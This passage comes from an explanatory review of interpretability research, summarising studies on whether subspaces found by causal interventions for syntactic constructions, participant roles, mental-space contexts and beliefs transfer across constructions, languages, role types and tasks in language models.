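When the researchers trained on one construction at a time, transfer was uneven. They treated the matrix of results as a network and counted, over a range of thresholds, how many constructions each construction transferred to and how many transferred to it.

Rare constructions, such as pseudo-clefts, tended to receive more transfer, and common ones tended to give more, though this second trend was weaker. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that a model develops a reliable way of handling common constructions because they are frequent, then reuses it for similar, rarer ones. Topicalisation is as rare as the pseudo-cleft but received little transfer, perhaps because it has no question word and is less similar to the common constructions. Relative clauses gave little transfer even though they are the most common construction.

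It is hard to separate the effects of frequency and similarity with only seven constructions, two of them nearly identical. The regression results suggest that similarity is at least part of the explanation. Transfer was stronger at every position between constructions embedded in the same kind of phrase, and at some positions between constructions that shared other features, such as the type of displaced word.

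Questions after "know" and "wonder" gained comparatively little from leave-one-out training, which fits poorly with the idea of reuse. The researchers suggest that such common constructions have their own mechanisms. But when they held out the "wonder" questions, the training data still contained the nearly identical "know" questions, so a mechanism shared by both should have transferred, unless the other five constructions shifted the learned direction away from it.

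### Across a clause boundary

Boguraev and colleagues also applied directions learned on single clauses to longer sentences such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The directions worked at "who", "the" and "nurse", but the model cannot yet tell at those words that a second clause will follow, so success there is hardly a test of transfer. The effect dropped at "said" and stayed low for the next two words. It then recovered gradually and was clearly above chance at "liked".

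They conclude that transfer across clause boundaries is not strong. The recovery at "liked" shows that the direction is not limited to single-clause sentences. At that verb, the model must predict whether an object comes next in both kinds of sentence. In the middle of the longer sentence, before the displaced word's verb appears, the model may store the information along another direction.

A role subspace learned on "Maya lent Omar a drill" might fail on "Priya said that Maya lent Omar a drill", even though Maya is the lender in both. Testing only at the end of the question could miss a failure earlier in the sentence.

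### A model trained on as much text as a child hears

The models in that study were trained on far more text than any person encounters. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, repeated part of the study with a much smaller model, trained on about 100 million words chosen to resemble what an English-speaking child encounters by the age of 12. They used main questions, which children hear often, and topicalisation, which they hardly ever hear. At 19 stages of training, they learned one direction for each construction and tested each direction on both constructions.

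The effects grew steadily with training. The log odds-ratio was about 0.8 after one million tokens and 3 after ten million, and rose above 8 only after about 50 million. The table shows the results after 100 million.

| Learned on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalisation | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Desai and Nair had predicted better transfer from the common construction (questions) to the rare one (topicalisation), but found the opposite. The direction learned on topicalisation kept 80% of its effect when tested on questions, while the direction learned on questions kept 59% when tested on topicalisation. Dividing the scores by the test construction's own result instead gives 74% and 63%, so the choice of ceiling does not explain the difference.

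They suggest that the model had developed a more specialised representation for questions because questions were so common in its training text. It is unclear whether the difference between the two directions of transfer lasts. According to the paper's text, they become similar after the first of ten passes through the training text, but the caption to the corresponding graph describes a difference that persists and grows slightly.

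As in the larger models, transfer was stronger when both objects were people or both were things. Desai and Nair caution that punctuation could affect their results, because the expected next token after a displaced object is always a question mark or a full stop. They did not include the control with intransitive verbs, which tests for this.

### Grammatical variables in fifteen languages

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, from August 2026, extends this kind of test to English, German, Dutch, French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Galician, Romanian, Russian, Bulgarian, Farsi, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Sasha Boguraev and his co-authors studied three constructions:

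- Number agreement, in 12 languages. "The man near the cabinet" takes "is" and "The men near the cabinet" takes "are".
- Pronoun gender, in 13 languages. "James lied because" leads to "he" and "Mary lied because" to "she".
- Displaced objects, in seven languages, with sentences such as "I know what she saw".

No construction covers all fifteen languages, since Chinese, for example, has no grammatical number. The models were mGPT and Tiny Aya, both built to be multilingual, and the one- and three-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. They reached at least 90% accuracy on 115 of the 128 combinations of model, language and construction.

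The researchers learned one direction for each position, layer, language and construction, and tested it on sentences in the other languages. In all four models and at all positions, the directions had significantly larger effects on these sentences than on the controls, which were ungrammatical output words and a different construction.

The base and source both came from the test language, so this tested only whether the direction can be reused and does not establish that the plural has the same value along it in English and Italian.

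The share of the effect that carried over to other languages depended on the construction. It was smaller for displaced objects than for the two kinds of agreement, because displaced objects had much larger effects within a language but effects of about the same size in other languages.

### Transfer declines with distance between languages

The researchers measured how different two languages are by taking the cosine distance between their syntax vectors from a database. They then fitted a regression to the log odds-ratios, with this distance, model size and their interaction as predictors. The regression also allowed for differences between models, training languages and test languages.

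Each distance coefficient below is the change in the log odds-ratio when the distance grows by one standard deviation. All nine are significant at p < 0.001.

| Construction | First position | Second position | Third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | −0.577 (first noun) | −0.558 (preposition) | −0.432 (second noun) |
| Pronoun gender | −0.462 (name) | −0.320 (verb) | −0.498 ("because") |
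| Displaced object | −0.544 (question word) | −0.781 (subject) | −1.04 (verb) |

Since these are logarithms, each additional standard deviation of distance divides the odds-ratio by about 1.4 for the weakest coefficient and about 2.8 for the strongest. The description of the regression does not exclude pairs with the same training and test language, which have a distance of zero and high scores. If the researchers included them, part of the slope reflects the change from the training language to any other language, regardless of distance.

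Model size made no significant difference on its own. At three of the six agreement positions, distance mattered slightly more in larger models. The results did not support the researchers' expectation that smaller models would reuse more directions because they have less capacity.

Language family predicted transfer less well than distance did. Transfer within a family was significantly better than transfer in general only for some models and positions in the agreement tasks, and never for displaced objects. Some languages were "hubs", with high transfer both to and from other languages. Languages with syntax close to that of many others were more likely to be hubs, with correlations of 0.59, 0.85 and 0.75 for the three constructions in mGPT. The amount of training text in a language was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.23, 0.72 and 0.20. Each correlation was based on only 7 to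 13 languages.

### Do matched templates only line up translations?

The templates are close translations of each other. "The man near the cabinet is" corresponds to "L'uomo vicino alla tavola è" in Italian, and the plural versions match just as closely. The researchers raise the objection that a learned direction might reflect matching words in the two languages, such as "men" and "uomini" or "are" and "sono", rather than grammatical number.

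Their first test used new output words, such as "has" and "have" instead of "is" and "are". For number agreement, transfer to these words was again consistently above both controls, so the direction is not limited to the verbs used in training.

The evidence from the other constructions is weaker. For displaced objects, transfer to new words was higher than in the control with ungrammatical words, but the difference was not significant at most positions. The researchers attribute this to the small number of languages and to the large within-language effects, which lower the normalised scores. They could not run the test for pronoun gender because there were no suitable words.

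Changing the output words also leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. The nouns that mark singular or plural still correspond across languages, so a direction could separate translations of "man" from translations of "men" and influence any verb that follows.

The second answer is that transfer declines as the languages' syntax becomes less similar. The researchers argue that this should not happen if the directions only matched translations. But a model may also match translations better in similar languages, which have more related words and more tokens in common. Syntactic distance was significantly correlated with overlap in tokens, grammatical features and related words, as these measures were with each other, and most of the correlations were strong. The researchers did not have enough data to separate the measures' effects. Transfer also occurred between languages with different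 scripts, so overlap in tokens cannot be the whole explanation.

A stricter test would use unrelated vocabulary in the second language and a different construction as well.

Even if a test of that kind succeeded, the languages' categories would still differ. The researchers give the example of Arabic, which has a singular, a plural, and a dual for exactly two things. A direction learned on English might shift Arabic words between singular and plural without revealing how the model represents the dual.

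The analogy with participant roles is also limited because the grammatical subject can have the same role in both languages. Maya is both the subject and the lender in "Maya lent Omar a drill" and in its German translation, so a direction for grammatical subject that worked equally well in English and German would look like a direction for the lender. Transfer to another language therefore cannot replace a test that changes the construction.

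### Earlier probes and patches across languages

The idea of a shared grammatical subspace is older than these interventions. According to the multilingual study, Ethan Chi, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning found in 2020 that several languages shared subspaces for grammatical relations in a multilingual version of BERT. In 2021, Isabel Papadimitriou and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise subjects in that model, and these also worked in other languages. Later researchers turned to interventions because a classifier that transfers shows that the information has a similar form in two languages, but not that the model uses it.

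Patching can also move information from one language to another. In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language. They patched the whole vector near the end of the prompt from the English version into the translation.

For 148 reading-comprehension questions in Italian, patching the second-to-last token at layer 14 corrected 68.9% of the answers. Some of these corrections could come from the answer letter alone, since a vector that carried "B" would correct any question whose answer is B. To test this, the researchers patched in vectors from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter, which corrected 41.2 percentage points fewer. The middle layers therefore carried information about the particular question in a form that the model could use in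 either language.

This test swapped values from English into Italian, unlike the DAS tests, so the same values had to work in both languages. But it replaced the whole vector and used general comprehension questions, so it cannot isolate a role.

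## Does one subspace serve different kinds of role?

A lender subspace that works for "lent", "borrowed" and their German translations might be specific to lending, or it might be part of something the model also uses for sellers, agents and believers. An experimenter could test this by filling in a transfer matrix with role types in place of templates.

The shape of the matrix depends on how the model organises roles. If one general selector picks out whichever participant a question asks about, every cell should be high. If each role type has its own code, only the diagonal should be high. If related types share a code, the high cells should form blocks, as in this invented matrix, where loans and sales share one:

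| Trained on | Lender or borrower | Seller or buyer | Agent or patient | Believer or observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender or borrower | high | high | low | low |
| Seller or buyer | high | high | low | low |
| Agent or patient | low | low | high | low |
| Believer or observer | low | low | low | high |

A low score in a matrix of role types is weaker evidence against a subspace than a low score in a matrix of wordings. "Maya lent Omar a drill" and "Omar borrowed a drill from Maya" have the same lender, so a subspace that works on only one of them does not represent the lender. But being a lender has no necessary connection with pushing someone, so a lender subspace that fails on "Maya pushed Omar" may still be a true lender variable, though a narrow one. High scores throughout the matrix call for the usual caution, because an order pointer would produce them too.

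### Reality, paintings, beliefs and the past

In July 2026, Oliver Steele, Jiangtao Wen and Yuxing Han published a matrix of this kind for contexts rather than participants, in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*. A cup can be blue in reality and green in a painting, in someone's belief or in the past. Formal theories of meaning analyse these contexts separately: a hypothetical concerns other possible worlds, the past tense concerns another time, and a belief depends on how the believer thinks of the object. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier instead explained them all by one operation, in which a speaker opens a "mental space" and places facts in it. The researchers wanted to know which account better describes a language model.

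Each item gives one object two colours, as in "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green", and ends with "Consider the cup". Other items replace the painting with a film, a dream, a belief, reported speech, the past, yesterday, a hypothetical or a mere possibility. The two statements appear in random order. The models were Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8B and Falcon3-3B.

From Qwen's activation at the last mention of the object, linear classifiers could read the real colour with 96% accuracy and the painted one with 94%, where chance was 25%. A direction that separated reality from a film also worked for other attributes, such as a person's hair, wealth and height, with 83% accuracy in Qwen and 89% in Pythia, so it cannot be a direction for colour words.

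The researchers then applied DAS at the same token to look for a subspace that, when swapped, makes the model name the colour from the alternative context. The table shows how often the swap worked in Qwen.

| What they swapped | Alternative colour named |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 58% |
| The average difference between the two contexts | 58% |
| Learned subspace, rank 1 | 88% |
| Learned subspace, rank 2 | 97% |
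| Learned subspace, rank 4 | 100% |

The 58% for a random direction is surprisingly high. The researchers call it leakage and suggest that a full-strength swap carries over the alternative colour whatever the direction. But a random direction normally accounts for a tiny part of the difference between two activations, so the model may also have often named the alternative colour without any swap.

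The transfer tests used rank 8 and a smaller set of contexts. Every subspace worked 100% of the time within its own context. Random subspaces of rank 8 produced the alternative colour in 28–38% of cases. That is lower than the floor for rank 1, even though a larger subspace replaces more of the activation, so the two tests probably differed in more than rank.

| Model | Success in other contexts | Transfer index, rank 8 | Range over three runs | Transfer index, rank 4 |
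|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81–85% | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 | 0.79 |
| Pythia-2.8B | about 92% | 0.885 | 0.882–0.889 | 0.82 |
| Falcon3-3B | 79–84% | 0.711 | 0.662–0.741 | 0.71 |

The index's ceiling is the subspace's score in its own context. For Qwen, a success rate of 83%, with a floor of about 37% and a ceiling of 100%, gives (0.83 − 0.37) / (1.00 − 0.37) = 0.73. All three averages pass the researchers' preset threshold of 0.7, but Qwen and Falcon pass only narrowly, and each had at least one run below it.

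A subspace learned on the past also worked for the future, which was not in its training data. It succeeded in 81–90% of cases, compared with 27–33% for random subspaces. These results come from a single run per model.

Subspaces learned on paintings transferred less well than the others in all three models. Classifiers separated the families of contexts more clearly. A classifier trained to tell one alternative context from reality was 89–92% accurate when tested on another context in the same family, such as the past and yesterday, and 53–76% accurate when tested on a context from a different family. Belief was no further from the hypothetical than from other contexts, although the distinction between the two is one of the sharpest in formal semantics. These comparisons are rough because most families contain only two contexts.

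### One selector, or only "not reality"?

Every item in the transfer test offered a real colour and an alternative. A subspace that encoded only "not the real one" would therefore control beliefs, paintings and hypotheticals equally well without distinguishing between them.

Other experiments in the same study suggest that this matters. They used contexts built out of other contexts, such as "Alice used to believe the cup was blue" alongside what Alice believes now. A subspace for the past belief and a subspace for the present belief each worked perfectly on its own question and not at all on the other's, and the two were nearly perpendicular. The results were similar for a painting of a photograph, a photograph of a painting, and a painting that someone has a belief about, where transfer was at most 2%.

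The companion paper by Steele and colleagues reports a similar separation between belief and reality. In three model families, the subspace that selects the believed colour at the question had little effect on questions about the real colour. The researchers reconcile this with the high transfer index by saying that alternative contexts share a selector with each other but not with reality. They leave open whether the selectors for two alternative contexts, such as a belief and a painting, would differ if tested against each other. The natural test would be a story in which the cup has one colour in reality, another in the painting and a third in Alice's belief.

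The colour itself did transfer in the compound contexts. At the colour word's token, a subspace learned on the past belief controlled the present belief at 90% or more of full strength, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The researchers conclude that the model stores values in a common format, which they call a slot, and uses a "router" at the question to choose among them.

A router of this kind determines which situation a statement belongs to, whereas a participant role concerns what someone does within a situation. In "Alice believes the cup is green", Alice is the believer whether the question is about her belief or about the real cup, and the possible answers are colours, not people. A test of the believer role would need two people, as in "Alice believes the cup is green, but Ben has seen that it is blue", and a question about who is mistaken. Swapping the role should then change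 the answer from "Alice" to "Ben". The mental-spaces experiments do not show that the router would do this.

They do show that a low-rank subspace can work in contexts with quite different wording and meaning, so a general selector for roles is at least plausible. The painting router also succeeded at least 98% of the time when the sentence was reworded with "shows", "depicts" or "according to". But it controls the colour the model reports, and another experiment in the study found that a different subspace sometimes controls the colour the model uses in its reasoning.

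### Four semantic roles, four circuits?

*Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion. The study looked for the attention heads and feed-forward layers that a model uses to complete sentences such as "The courier delivered the package with the", where the next word should be an instrument, such as "truck". If the sentence ends in "to the" instead, the next word should be a destination, such as "office". The main analysis covers two roles that take part in the event, beneficiary and instrument, and two that describe its circumstances, location and time.

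They ran the model on two prompts that differ only in the words that introduce the role, and gave each connection between two components a score:

S(u→v) = (difference in u's output between the prompts) · (average gradient at v).

The gradient measures how much the model's error changes when the input to v changes. The score therefore estimates how the error would change if v received u's output from the other prompt. The 200 connections with the largest scores form the circuit for that role. In Pythia-1B, the top 20 components accounted for 90–94% of the total score for each role.

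Aljaafari and colleagues report consistently low overlap between the circuits and take this as evidence of separate mechanisms, but their detailed description of the final circuits gives a different impression. The table lists each circuit's size and attention heads, numbered by layer and head.

| Role | Components | Attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 16 | none |
| Instrument | 20 | 3.7, 6.0, 12.2, 14.5 |
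| Location | 20 | 1.0, 12.2, 13.4, 14.5 |
| Beneficiary | 22 | 1.0, 6.0, 12.2, 14.5, 15.0, 15.5 |

Heads 12.2 and 14.5 appear in three of the four circuits. The components that are not attention heads overlap even more. Each circuit has 16 of them, and Pythia-1B has only 18 (16 feed-forward layers, the input and the output), so any two of these circuits share at least 14. The instrument and location circuits share at least 16 components in total out of at most 24, an overlap of at least 67%. The low figures presumably come from a different selection of components, perhaps a shorter list of the most important ones.

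The task also makes it hard to isolate the role. Instruments were tools such as "hammer" and "knife", beneficiaries were people, and locations were places. A component that helps predict tools would belong to the instrument circuit even if it had no information about who used what. The researchers partly addressed the wording by testing paraphrases, such as "using the" in place of "with the". The circuits worked about as well on the paraphrases. The share of the model's performance that they reproduced rose by 2 points for instruments and fell by 5 for locations. But the word to be predicted stayed the same, so this test does not separate the role from the kind of word that fills it.

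The evidence is partly causal. The scores only estimate an intervention's effect, but the researchers also ran the model with everything outside the circuit switched off. For beneficiaries, removing the circuit never lowered performance enough to meet their criterion for necessity.

### Why overlap and transfer can disagree

Even an accurate count of shared components would not predict whether a subspace transfers. Suppose one head writes the role into the residual stream for loans and another does so for sales, both along the direction (1, 0). A swap along (1, 0) then works for both, although the two circuits have no head in common. If instead a single head writes loan roles along (1, 0) and sale roles along (0, 1), the circuits are identical, but a subspace learned on loans has no effect on sales.

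The mental-spaces study found a case close to the first of these. The subspace transferred between contexts, but the attention heads that brought each context's colour to the output overlapped only partly, and the amount of overlap varied between models.

Overlap can also come from components that almost every task uses. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared circuits for grammatical tasks with circuits for other tasks, including some with no linguistic structure. All the circuits shared a set of feed-forward layers, and excluding those layers cut the circuits to half their size or less. The 14 or more components that the semantic-role circuits share may also be ones that most tasks use, in which case they are not evidence of a shared role code either.

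### Tensor product representations

So far, a role has been something a question selects. A model must also record which person has which role, and a plain sum of vectors cannot do this. If Maya is (1, 0), Omar is (0, 1), lender is (1, 0) and borrower is (0, 1), the four vectors add to (2, 2) whoever lent the drill.

In 1987, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution called a tensor product representation. Each filler has a vector f and each role a vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r multiplies every entry of f by every entry of r and arranges the results in a grid. The grids for all the fillers are added together. Suppose the vectors for Maya and the lender role are both (1, 0), and those for Omar and the borrower role are both (0, 1). If Maya is the lender and Omar the borrower, the sum has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). If they swap roles, the rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0), so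 the two situations have different representations.

A model's activations need not look like such a grid, so the version that researchers now test allows a further linear map W and a constant vector b:

activation = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b.

In this formula, each of the three predicted matrices corresponds to a different relation between the vectors for lender and seller. The two vectors would be the same with a general selector and unrelated with separate codes. With blocks, they would share a large component.

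It also implies a limit on swaps of the kind DAS performs. Turning Maya from lender into borrower changes her term by f ⊗ (r_borrower − r_lender), which depends on f, Maya's own vector. A fixed direction therefore cannot produce the right change for every name, except to the extent that the names' vectors are alike. A fixed direction would work for every name if the model added a role vector to the filler's vector. The mental-spaces study found something close to this additive structure for objects and contexts, where a sum of one term for each explained 92–95% of the variation.

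### Replacing activations with the formula

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) tests how well the formula describes trained networks. Its method, DISCOVER, starts from a role scheme, which is a hypothesis about the roles. It fits the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b so that the formula reproduces the network's activations as closely as possible. The researchers then replace the real activations with the formula's output and check whether the network's answer is still correct.

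They first tested the method on small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. They then applied it to the vector at the full stop in seven language models, using a separate decoder trained to reconstruct the sentence from that vector. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the roles "subject", "verb" and "object" allowed perfect reconstruction. But the subject always comes first in these sentences, so the result does not distinguish grammatical roles from positions.

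More complex sentences, including passives and sentences with two clauses, could separate them. On these sentences, a scheme based on each word's position, counted from both ends of the sentence, worked much better than one based on its place in the syntactic tree. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the full stop mainly carries the order of the words. Anyone looking for roles at that token is therefore likely to encounter a shortcut based on word order.

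The results were different when the researchers studied how GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, performs six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three ways of rewriting a sentence, such as turning it into the passive. They replaced the activations for the whole input, apart from fixed wording, at every layer. They compared roles based on position with task-specific roles, such as "adjective modifying the object" or "second letter in the list called x". The task-specific roles did best on all six tasks, with accuracy at most 2.4 percentage points below the model's own.

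It did best when each token's vector could hold role and filler pairs for all the earlier words as well as its own. A role subspace learned at one token may therefore capture only one copy of information that the model keeps in many places.

### Moving a word to another role

If the formula is right, an experimenter can change a word's role by subtracting one term and adding another. To move "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtracted the term for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added the term for it as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS should then continue the text as it would after "The polite economists stopped the tourists". The table shows some of their results.

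| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Exchange two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a program | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |

Across 31 kinds of edit, including some that replaced a filler without changing its role, the average was 90.3%. In two of the sentence tasks, edits that followed the structure of the sentence succeeded, while edits that followed only word order mostly failed, so the model's use of these roles depends on more than word position.

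These interventions are causal. DAS trains a subspace to change the model's answer, whereas DISCOVER fits only the activations, and the researchers test the edits afterwards. DISCOVER therefore can't select a direction just because it changes the answer as intended.

Editing only the word's own token was nearly enough to replace a filler. Changing a role succeeded much less often unless the edit also covered the other tokens that carried information about the role. This may partly explain why a single-token swap sometimes fails to change a role even when the model represents it.

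### Words in roles they never had

The formula could also fit well without any general role vector, by learning one vector for "scientist as subject" and an unrelated one for "scientist as object". To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs of word and role, such as "scientist" as subject, when they fitted the formula, and then tested it on sentences containing those pairs.

The results were compared with a demanding baseline, a decoder that correctly identifies the leftover words but places them at random. With three unfamiliar pairs, there are 3! = 6 ways to place the words, so this decoder is right one time in six. With n unfamiliar pairs, its accuracy is 1/n!. When there were several unfamiliar pairs, accuracy was well above the baseline for five of the six GPT-OSS tasks, all except arithmetic. Accuracy was also above the baseline for the full-stop vectors of all seven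 language models.

This is good evidence that a role such as "subject" has its own representation, which combines with many fillers. It does not show whether different kinds of role share a representation, because the researchers fitted a new formula for each task and layer. The GPT-OSS tasks also used active sentences, so the role labelled "subject" could be "agent" throughout.

A good fit also doesn't show which role scheme the network uses. Roles that count position from both ends can reproduce roles that count only from the left, so they would also fit a network that uses only the second kind. McCoy and colleagues accept this limitation because they claim only that some role and filler structure exists, and they leave the exact structure to later work.

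An experimenter could nevertheless use DISCOVER to test the three matrices directly. They would fit one formula to sentences about loans, sales and pushes together, then replace the vector for "lender" with the vector for "seller" and check whether the model still identified the lender.

### Roles that interfere with each other

If role types share neurons but not a code, they may interfere with each other. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, found signs of this in four small models that they trained on Wikipedia text. The models then learned to answer questions about roles, such as "Who took a walk?" for the agent, by marking words in a sentence.

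Before this second stage of training, the researchers identified neurons whose activity distinguished one role from the others and set their weights to zero. They measured the effect on questions about that role using F1, which scores from 0 to 100 how well the marked words match the right answer. The table gives the change in F1 points. Model sizes exclude the word vectors.

| Neurons removed | 0.4 million parameters | 3.2 million | 18.9 million | 56.7 million |
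|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | −2.9 | −1.9 | +1.9 | +14.4 |
| Time | −2.4 | −4.9 | −2.4 | −4.9 |
| Location | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Manner | +3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +3.8 |

Removing the agent neurons hurt the two smaller models and helped the two larger ones. In the largest model, F1 for agents rose from 9.6 to 24.0. Removing the time neurons from that model lowered its score on time questions but raised its score over all roles by 1.0 point. Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that neurons that help with one role can suppress others in larger models.

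The intervention is causal, but training continued after certain neurons were removed, so it shows what a model can learn without them rather than how the intact model uses them. The figures for the four models also come from single runs with very low starting scores. The zeros for location mean little because the models started at 3.6 points or below. There is stronger evidence that the agent effect weakens, since this also happened in GPT-2 and Pythia models over five runs each, with random neurons as a control.

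This result is a reason to record more than success or failure in the transfer matrix. A subspace learned on agents could overlap with the time subspace enough to disturb it but not enough to control it. Swapping the agent subspace would then produce wrong answers that match neither the base nor the source.

### A direction for social roles

Social roles, which are roles in a different sense, do share a prominent direction. In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) told models to adopt 75 roles on five levels, from individuals such as a worried parent to roles such as World Bank president. Each model answered 240 questions in every role, under five versions of the instruction. The researchers averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the mean for the two lowest levels from the mean for the two highest.

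In Qwen3-8B, the resulting direction was almost the same as the one along which the 75 roles varied most (cosine similarity 0.97), which accounted for 53% of the variation between roles. The average position along the resulting direction rose with each level, from 0.5 to 11.1, 17.3, 22.6 and 23.3. The middle level was not used to define the direction. The order also held when the model processed the same text in every role, so it does not depend on differences in what the model wrote.

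These geometric results are correlational. The causal evidence comes from steering. Qin and colleagues added the direction to the activations while the model wrote an answer, and had another model rate the answer from 1 (individual and local) to 5 (institutional and large-scale). On 12 prompts that invited local answers, steering raised the average rating from 2.00 to 3.17 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.17 to 2.67 in Qwen3-8B. Random directions did not have this effect. Steering Llama in the opposite direction on general policy questions lowered its rating from 4.53 to 3.13, but 42.5% of the answers were degenerate text.

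The direction distinguishes the kinds of character a model can play, but not who did what to whom. Qin and colleagues also note that scale goes together with authority, institutional vocabulary and longer time horizons, so the direction may reflect any of these.

If the model represents described participants along the same direction as the characters it plays, that direction could still affect a lending template in which banks lend to students, because banks and students also differ in social scale. A subspace could then separate banks from students on every item without representing who lent to whom. Testing it on "The student lent the bank twenty euros" would reveal this, because the student is the lender.

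## Does it carry over when the model must do something else with the role?

A subspace that changes the name a model reports may have no effect on what the model infers from the role. For example, "Maya lent Omar a drill" can be followed by "The borrower is" or "The person who must return the drill is". The answer to both is Omar, but the second also requires the model to infer that the borrower must return the drill. Suppose an experimenter trains a subspace on the first prompt, at the end of the sentence about the loan, and uses it to make Maya the borrower. If the model uses the same subspace for the inference, both answers change to Maya. If the subspace affects only the report, the model names Maya as the borrower but still answers that Omar must return the drill.

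Since both answers are names, a subspace that only made "Maya" more likely would also pass the test. A rule whose answer isn't a name avoids this problem. Given "Borrowers sign the red form and lenders sign the blue form", the model should complete "Omar signs the" with "red" before the swap and "blue" after it.

### Reporting a value and reasoning from it

The mental-spaces study ran a test of this kind with colours, using the rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. The researchers trained one subspace to change the colour the model reports and another to change the person it chooses under the rule, then tested each subspace on both answers.

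| Model | Subspace trained on | Reported colour changed | Conclusion changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Reported colour | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Conclusion | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Falcon3-3B | Reported colour | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Falcon3-3B | Conclusion | 0.29 | 1.00 |

After a swap from blue to red, Qwen output red but still assigned the object to Anna. Both subspaces belong to the same token, so a swap at that token could have changed who got the object. The two subspaces were also poorly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.11 in Qwen and 0.17 in Falcon.

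The separation was less clean in Falcon, where the subspace for the reported colour also changed about half of the conclusions. Pythia-2.8B could not apply the rule, so its results cannot be interpreted. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the study used only one rule.

The 0.32 and 0.29 are also hard to interpret. A subspace for the conclusion only has to separate Anna's two colours from Ben's, so it doesn't have to determine which colour the model reports. The 0.00 is more surprising, because the colour fully determines the person. DAS may have found directions that change only the reported colour, since it was trained only to change that. Training one subspace on both answers would show whether a single set of directions can change them together.

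The researchers suggest that the model goes back to the colour each time it needs it, and that it uses different features of the colour to report the rule than to apply it. They link this to evidence that the reasoning a model writes out can differ from the computation behind its answer.

Dawlah and colleagues draw a related distinction for agents and patients, between what a model reports about roles and what it uses to assign them. Besides the pushes described earlier, they removed the ten most active vocabulary-linked directions from the activation and compared the damage on questions about roles with that on questions about which person matched a professional cue. Only Gemma-3-27B-IT showed damage specific to roles. Their distinction concerns how the model assigns a role, whereas the sorting rule tests what it does with a value afterwards.

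### Stated and derived values

A model may also have to infer a role before it can report it. For example, a prompt might contain "Maya owns the drill, and Omar has it until Friday" instead of "Omar is the borrower."

Steele and colleagues made this comparison for beliefs. In the stated version, the text says Anna believes the cup is blue. In the derived version, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna paint, so Carol should think the cup is blue. In both versions, the model has to name the believed colour.

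The mental-spaces study extended the comparison to hypotheticals and paintings. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-14B on a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is the effect of the trained subspace on its own kind of value.

| Context | Trained on stated, tested on derived | Trained on derived, tested on stated |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Hypothetical | 0.33 | 0.86 |
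| Painting | 0.64 | 0.51 |

Transfer was well above the floor in every case. For beliefs, the two subspaces had eight dimensions each and shared about three.

The model seems to take an extra step for derived beliefs. When Steele and colleagues changed which painter the observer saw, Qwen2.5-7B's derived belief changed in 99% of cases. Adding a sentence about what a character could see left the stated beliefs unchanged. So the model arrives at the colour differently for stated and derived beliefs, but stores it along partly shared directions.

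The differences between the two directions of transfer are less consistent across models. An instruction-tuned 7B version of Qwen scored 0.47 from stated to derived beliefs and 0.89 in the other direction, but an instruction-tuned OLMo-2 model was almost symmetric. The large difference for hypotheticals also disappeared in Mistral-Small-24B.

These results are compatible with the failure on the sorting rule. With a derived belief, the model infers the value that the swap changes, then uses it as before, to name a colour. With the sorting rule, the model must infer something further from that value. A subspace for the borrower might therefore work however the model learned who borrowed the drill, yet fail to change the model's answer about who must return it.

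### Why the choice of token can decide the result

Steele and colleagues also compared subspaces at two tokens, using stories in which Anna believes a cup is one colour but it is really another. They trained subspaces on questions about either the believed colour or the real one, then tested them on questions about the other. The last column gives the belief-to-reality result first, then the reverse.

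| Model | Transfer at the colour word | Transfer at the end of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.95 | 0.16 / 0.01 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.87 | 0.01 / 0.00 |

The researchers report 89–95% transfer at the colour word, but the OLMo-2 figure in their table is slightly below that range. At the end of the question, every result was below 0.30, the limit they set before testing the models other than Qwen.

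As in the compound contexts, the slot for the colour is at the colour word, and the router that chooses between contexts is at the end of the question. An experimenter would find no separation between belief and reality by looking only at the colour word, and almost no sharing by looking only at the question.

The colour word contains information about the context, even though the swapped subspace does not control it. In an instruction-tuned Qwen model, a linear classifier at that token distinguished belief from reality perfectly in layers 1 to 28.

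To check that the model normally uses the subspaces at the question, Steele and colleagues removed them during ordinary runs, without swapping anything in. In OLMo-2, accuracy fell from 96% to 0% on belief questions and from 100% to 2% on reality questions. Removing a random subspace or the other question's subspace had almost no effect. This makes it unlikely that the swaps worked only through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

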